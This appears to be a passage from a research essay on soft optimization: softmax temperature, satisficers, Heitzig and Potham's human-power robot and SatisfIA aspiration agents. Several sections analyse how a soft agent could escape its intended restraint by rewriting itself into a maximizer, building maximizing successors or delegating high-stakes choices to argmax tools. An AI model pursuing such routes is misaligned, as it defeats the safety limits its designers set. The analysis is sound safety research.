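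After a warm-up at 1.0, the method chose temperatures around 1.3, then gradually lowered them during training. Wang and Ni saw the same pattern of early exploration and later cooling in simulated robots, though this method could not choose a temperature below 0.6. Average accuracy was 44.5%, compared with 42.6% for the best fixed temperature. But when Zhou and colleagues ran the method on their own models, it did worse than the best fixed temperature at both model sizes, so the benefit seems to depend on the model or the training data.

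No model in these experiments considered its temperature and decided whether to change it. No published test appears to have given a language model control of its own sampling settings and recorded what it chose. In the closest experiment, Wang and colleagues trained their networks to follow instructions about randomness. The model lowered its average temperature from 0.72 to 0.61 when asked for low diversity and raised it to 0.82 when asked for high diversity. When told to have no randomness at all, it lowered its temperature only modestly. Because the model was carrying out a user's request, these results are no evidence of what it would prefer.

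A model's response to a direct offer would also be hard to interpret. When Song and colleagues asked four models to report their temperature, three answered "high" more often after writing about a fictional creature than after writing about an elephant. A model asked to choose a temperature might similarly pick one that suited the topic, without any view about its own randomness.

The temperature setting might not control how much the model's decisions vary. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which models had to draw at random from a stated distribution, such as an even spread over several options. Their draws failed to match the distribution at every temperature from 0 to 2, and raising the temperature as far as 10 didn't fix this. A tester would therefore have to record which temperature the model picked and also measure how much its decisions varied after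 the change.

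## Whether soft optimizers build or become maximizers

A designer who makes an AI soft wants it to stay soft once it can rewrite its code or build other programs. Researchers first doubted that it would when they studied satisficers, which accept any plan whose expected utility meets a fixed threshold. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes a satisficer that values paperclips and has a target of nine expected paperclips. It meets the target once it has a 90% probability of having made ten, whereas a maximizer would keep turning everything it could reach into paperclips.

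Armstrong argues that this restraint won't last. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. So unless other agents punish maximizers, a maximizer in the satisficer's place can be expected to do at least as well. If the satisficer has a strategy that meets its target, it can also meet the target by becoming a maximizer and leaving the strategy to its new self. That may be easier, because the strategy could be complicated and the rewrite simple.

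This shows that a satisficer would accept becoming a maximizer, but an agent that already meets its target has no reason to prefer the change. BruceyB, a commenter on Armstrong's post, described a case in which a satisficer does have a reason. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine and, if she refuses, ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she expects 8.5 and misses her target. A maximizer would refuse the nine and get ten, which raises the expected total to 9, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

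She needs to do this only because she decides one move at a time. If she could choose a whole strategy at the start and keep to it, she would plan to refuse the nine, and so act like a maximizer without changing her code. The example also depends on what "satisficer" means. If paperclips beyond the ninth were worth nothing to Sally, she would expect 8.5 either way and leave her code unchanged. But she would already be a maximizer, with a utility function capped at nine, and Armstrong notes that such an agent might count its paperclips obsessively to be more certain that it has enough.

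Forbidding the agent to modify its own code would not remove the problem. Another commenter thought the more likely danger was that a satisficer would build a maximizing "minion" to gather resources, and that the minion would keep going after the satisficer was satisfied.

### The search for another way to optimize

Yudkowsky's open problem in Arbital's *Other-izing* is to find a way of optimizing that suits an agent with limited computing power and that the agent would keep. Maximizing doesn't suit such an agent because it can't work out the expected utility of every possible action. Satisficing takes less computation but wastes utility. If a plan has an expected utility of 0.98 and the bar is 0.95, the satisficer would equally accept mixing in a 3% chance of a plan worth nothing. Satisficers also aren't reflectively stable, and neither is a "meliorizer", which replaces its current policy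 only with a better one, because becoming a maximizer may be an improvement.

The ideal design would also have a setting for how hard the agent optimizes. Temperature is such a setting, so softmax is a natural candidate.

In *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, Armstrong offers a counterexample to the idea that every such design becomes a maximizer. A "doubly bounded satisficer" tries to keep the expected value of its utility function U between two bounds. In general it won't become a U-maximizer, which might overshoot the upper bound, or a U-minimizer, which might fall below the lower one.

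If the agent faces no uncertainty, it picks a policy whose utility lies between the bounds. It could also turn itself into a maximizer of a different function, V, which is 1 when U is within the bounds and 0 otherwise.

Under uncertainty, an agent can maximize V without keeping its expected utility within the bounds. In Armstrong's example, suppose the bounds are 0.45 and 0.55. The agent will see two numbers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and receive whichever it picks as its utility. Picking at random gives 0.5 on average, which is within the bounds. Always picking the larger gives 0.667 and always picking the smaller gives 0.333, which are both outside them. Maximizing V gives 0.5 if the agent breaks ties at random, but 0.642 if it breaks them in favour of the larger number.

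Other bounds require stranger policies. If the bounds were 0.515 and 0.525, the agent could pick the larger number when both exceed one half and otherwise pick at random, which gives 0.521. Armstrong observes that this policy doesn't maximize any natural utility function.

The agent may also prefer to stay ignorant. With the original bounds, if it learns before choosing that the numbers are 0.8 and 0.9, no action can bring its expected utility below 0.8. An agent that can modify itself can avoid this problem by first making itself ignore the information.

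Armstrong says the design isn't directly useful and doesn't become a maximizer, "at least not directly". The agent could still create one indirectly by tossing a coin and building a U-maximizer on heads and a U-minimizer on tails, for an average of 0.5. This satisfies the agent's bounds because they apply to the average, even though both possible successors are extreme.

### Where softmax fits

A softmax agent whose randomness is error is less likely to stay soft than a satisficer. Suppose an agent can build a successor to choose between options worth 1 and 0. A satisficer that accepts any expected value of at least 0.7 would be indifferent between a successor that is right 73.1% of the time and one that is always right. The error-prone agent strictly prefers the one that is always right, by 0.269 per choice, even without an outside incentive.

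An agent that wants its choices to vary is a more plausible solution to Yudkowsky's problem than a satisficer. A satisficer has no preference among the many policies that meet its threshold, but this agent strictly prefers its own probabilities to any others. It can also avoid evaluating every option by using the accept-or-reject procedure of Ortega and colleagues, as long as it knows the highest utility available.

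This agent is stable because it, too, maximizes an objective, E[u] + T·H(p). Its safety depends on whether that objective also keeps it from building something that maximizes u alone, which in turn depends on whose choices the entropy term includes.

### Keeping the small choices and delegating the large ones

Suppose an agent with T = 1 has a tool that always takes the highest-utility option. If the entropy term counts every choice made on the agent's behalf, the agent would rather build a softmax tool with T = 1.

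Now suppose the entropy term counts only the agent's own acts. Each day the agent faces an important choice, between options worth 1 and 0, and a trivial one, between two pens both worth 0. The tool makes any choice the agent doesn't.

| Choices the agent makes itself | Expected utility | Entropy of its own acts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.731 | 1.275 | 2.006 |
| Only the important one | 0.731 | 0.582 | 1.313 |
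| Only the trivial one | 1 | 0.693 | 1.693 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent does best by making both choices, and handing over both would lower its score by 1.006. But if it has time for only one choice a day, it keeps the choice about pens and gives the important one to the tool, which is a maximizer. This raises its score from 1.313 to 1.693 and leaves its own behaviour as random as possible.

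A soft optimizer is more likely to delegate a choice to a maximizer when the stakes are high. If the options are worth s and 0, the agent gives up log[1 + exp(−s)] by delegating, which is 0.313 when s is 1, 0.007 when s is 5 and 0.00005 when s is 10. At high stakes, even a tiny saving of time would therefore be reason enough to delegate.

The agent can exploit the same gap even when it has enough time, because starting a tool is an act that it can vary. Suppose it can take an option worth 1, take an option worth 0, or start either of two identical argmax tools. Three of these four acts lead to the better outcome. The agent spreads its choices over all four, scores 2.214, and gets the better outcome 89.1% of the time. With a hundred identical tools, that would rise to 99.6%. Its temperature is still 1 and its acts are more varied than before, but its results are close to a maximizer's.

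A designer could try to prevent this by making the entropy term cover the choices of every tool and successor. But then any tool that tossed a fair coin for no purpose would add 0.693 to the score with each toss, so the agent would have a reason to build as many of these tools as it could. A safer term would measure the spread of results from a fixed list of choices, whether the agent, a tool or a successor makes them. Starting either of two identical tools would then count as the same result. The designer would have to decide in advance which choices belong on the list and which differences between results count.

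An agent that needs effort to choose precisely can delegate the choice instead. Suppose each nat of precision takes 1 unit of effort, measured on the same scale as utility. The agent would then give up as much as 0.380 units of utility to have an argmax tool choose for it between options worth 1 and 0. If it first needed 5 units of effort to check that the tool shared its goals, it would make up for that effort after 14 such choices.

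This agent also delegates its important choices first. For options worth s and 0, the most it would give up to use the tool is

log 2 − log[1 + exp(−s)]

which rises from zero toward 0.693 as s grows. If each use of the tool takes 0.5, the agent will use it whenever the options differ by more than about 1.55 and make the smaller choices itself. Armstrong's satisficer reasons in much the same way when it becomes a maximizer because that is easier than working out a complicated strategy. A designer who relies on the price of precision to keep an agent soft is relying on nobody offering it a cheap and capable tool.

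### Soft maximization of human power

Some current proposals for safer AI depend on this kind of softness. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a robot that tries to increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have, without trying to learn which goals they actually have. The robot measures a person's power in bits, so someone who can reliably bring about either of two outcomes has one bit.

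The robot gives each action a negative score Q, where scores closer to zero are better, and chooses an action with probability proportional to

(−Q)^(−β)

This is the softmax rule applied to −log(−Q), with inverse temperature β. At β = 5, an action that scores −1 is 32 times as likely as one that scores −2. If both scores double, the odds stay the same, unlike in an ordinary softmax.

Heitzig and Potham keep β finite partly so that the robot explores. They also worry that their measure may miss some important aspect of power, which a full maximizer might drive to a very undesirable state. In a small simulated world where a person was stuck behind a locked door, they trained a robot whose β ended at 5. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

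The robot's randomness in this design fits the noise interpretation. When the robot estimates how well things will go, it averages over its own random acts and adds no bonus for entropy, so randomness can only lower its score when some actions are better than others. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that opens boxes of switches, some of which would destroy the world. Because β is finite, the robot might flip one of these switches, so at some point it should stop opening boxes. With a smaller β, it should stop earlier but is also more likely to open another box "by mistake". Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could plan with a small β, to allow for its errors, and act with a larger one, to make fewer of them.

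An error-prone agent would make the same kind of adjustment to itself, but a larger one. I think a robot with this objective would usually choose a higher β if it could. The variance argument doesn't prove this, because the robot's policy affects how much power people have, and therefore the reward itself.

That effect on people probably gives the robot another reason to be predictable. In Heitzig and Potham (2026), *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the robot may commit in advance to a policy with no randomness. They prove that if β is infinite and the robot serves one perfectly rational person, it does at least as well, and usually better, by committing to the policy it would have followed anyway, because the person can then plan around it.

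A soft robot has more to gain from such a commitment. Suppose a person can order it to do either of two things. If it always obeys, the person has one bit of power, but if it does the wrong thing 26.9% of the time, the person has only 0.10 bits under the setting that Heitzig and Potham favour, which gives extra weight to reliability. A robot that could bind itself to obey would therefore have a strong reason to remove the randomness from those choices. This would presumably be good, since the designers wanted softness to protect against errors in the measure of power and did not want the robot to disobey about a quarter of its orders.

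The 2026 paper doesn't discuss whether the robot would rewrite its β or build a successor with a different one, and the 2025 paper analyses no situation that includes that choice. Both papers do consider a change that the robot wouldn't choose. To stop people from depending on it too heavily, designers could make it plan as if it had a small probability of turning into an agent that minimizes human power.

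### Aiming for a target

SatisfIA, a volunteer project led by Heitzig, goes further and avoids utility functions. According to the project's 2024 description, its agents receive an "aspiration", which in the simplest case is a target for the average value of some quantity. The agent considers one action that would fall short of the target and another that would overshoot it, then picks between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target.

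With options worth 1 and 0 and a target of 0.731, this agent takes the better option 73.1% of the time, like the softmax agent at T = 1. It would refuse to become a maximizer, because a maximizer would get 1 and miss the target. If the target is an interval instead of a single value, the agent closely resembles Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer.

It also shares that agent's weakness, since very different outcomes can produce the same average. The SatisfIA researchers describe an agent told to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. A crude version might randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. They therefore add measures that steer the agent away from extreme actions, but these are hard to get right. In one example, an agent has a week to collect fourteen apples and can pick up to six a day. One simple measure of extremeness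 made it pick as many as it could on the first two days, and another made it wait and then pick as many as it could at the end.

The project requires programmers to hard-code the agent's decision algorithm so that it can't emerge from training. This would make the agent's starting design known, but the agent could still act through others. The agent in the example could meet its target by running an argmax tool with probability 73.1% and otherwise doing nothing. In a footnote, the SatisfIA researchers say that an agent might "outsource" maximization and that a rule against it would have to forbid causing other agents to maximize, but they leave this outside the project's scope.

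### When the temperature stays and the softness goes

Even if a designer solved all these problems, and the agent kept T = 1 in itself and in everything it built, it would still act like a maximizer whenever one option had far higher utility than the rest.

Suppose an agent at temperature 1 chooses among a million ordinary plans worth 0 and one extreme plan that its utility function overrates. If the function gives the extreme plan a value of 10, the agent picks it 2.2% of the time. If the value is 20, it picks it 99.8% of the time. A more capable agent will probably find plans that score higher, so the same temperature will restrain it less, even if it never modifies itself or builds anything.

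Heitzig and Potham's rule has the same limitation. Multiplying all scores by the same factor doesn't change its choice probabilities, but the odds still shift toward an action when its score rises relative to the others. In the 2026 paper's version, which measures scores in bits, an action that scores four bits higher than another is about a million times as likely to be chosen at β = 5.

Designers could instead let the temperature rise with the stakes. SatisfIA suggests setting it automatically to keep a fixed ratio between the probabilities of the most and least likely actions. If that ratio is ten, an agent choosing between options worth 1 and 0 takes the better one 90.9% of the time, and it would do the same if they were worth 1,000 and 0.

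But this rule gives every available disaster a substantial probability. Adding a third option worth −9 raises the temperature from 0.43 to 4.34. The agent then takes the best option 52.8% of the time, the middle one 41.9% and the disaster 5.3%. At a fixed temperature of 0.43, it would choose the disaster less than once in a billion times. SatisfIA applies its rule to scores for safety or performance. It also suggests screening out actions that score badly before the random choice, so its agents would avoid the disasters that the screening catches.

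The better temperature rule therefore depends on which mistakes the designer expects in the utility function. A fixed temperature protects well against disasters that the function rates as bad, but almost not at all against one that it rates very highly. With fixed odds of ten to one, the agent would pick the overrated plan among the million ordinary ones only about once in 100,000 choices, however highly the function rated it.
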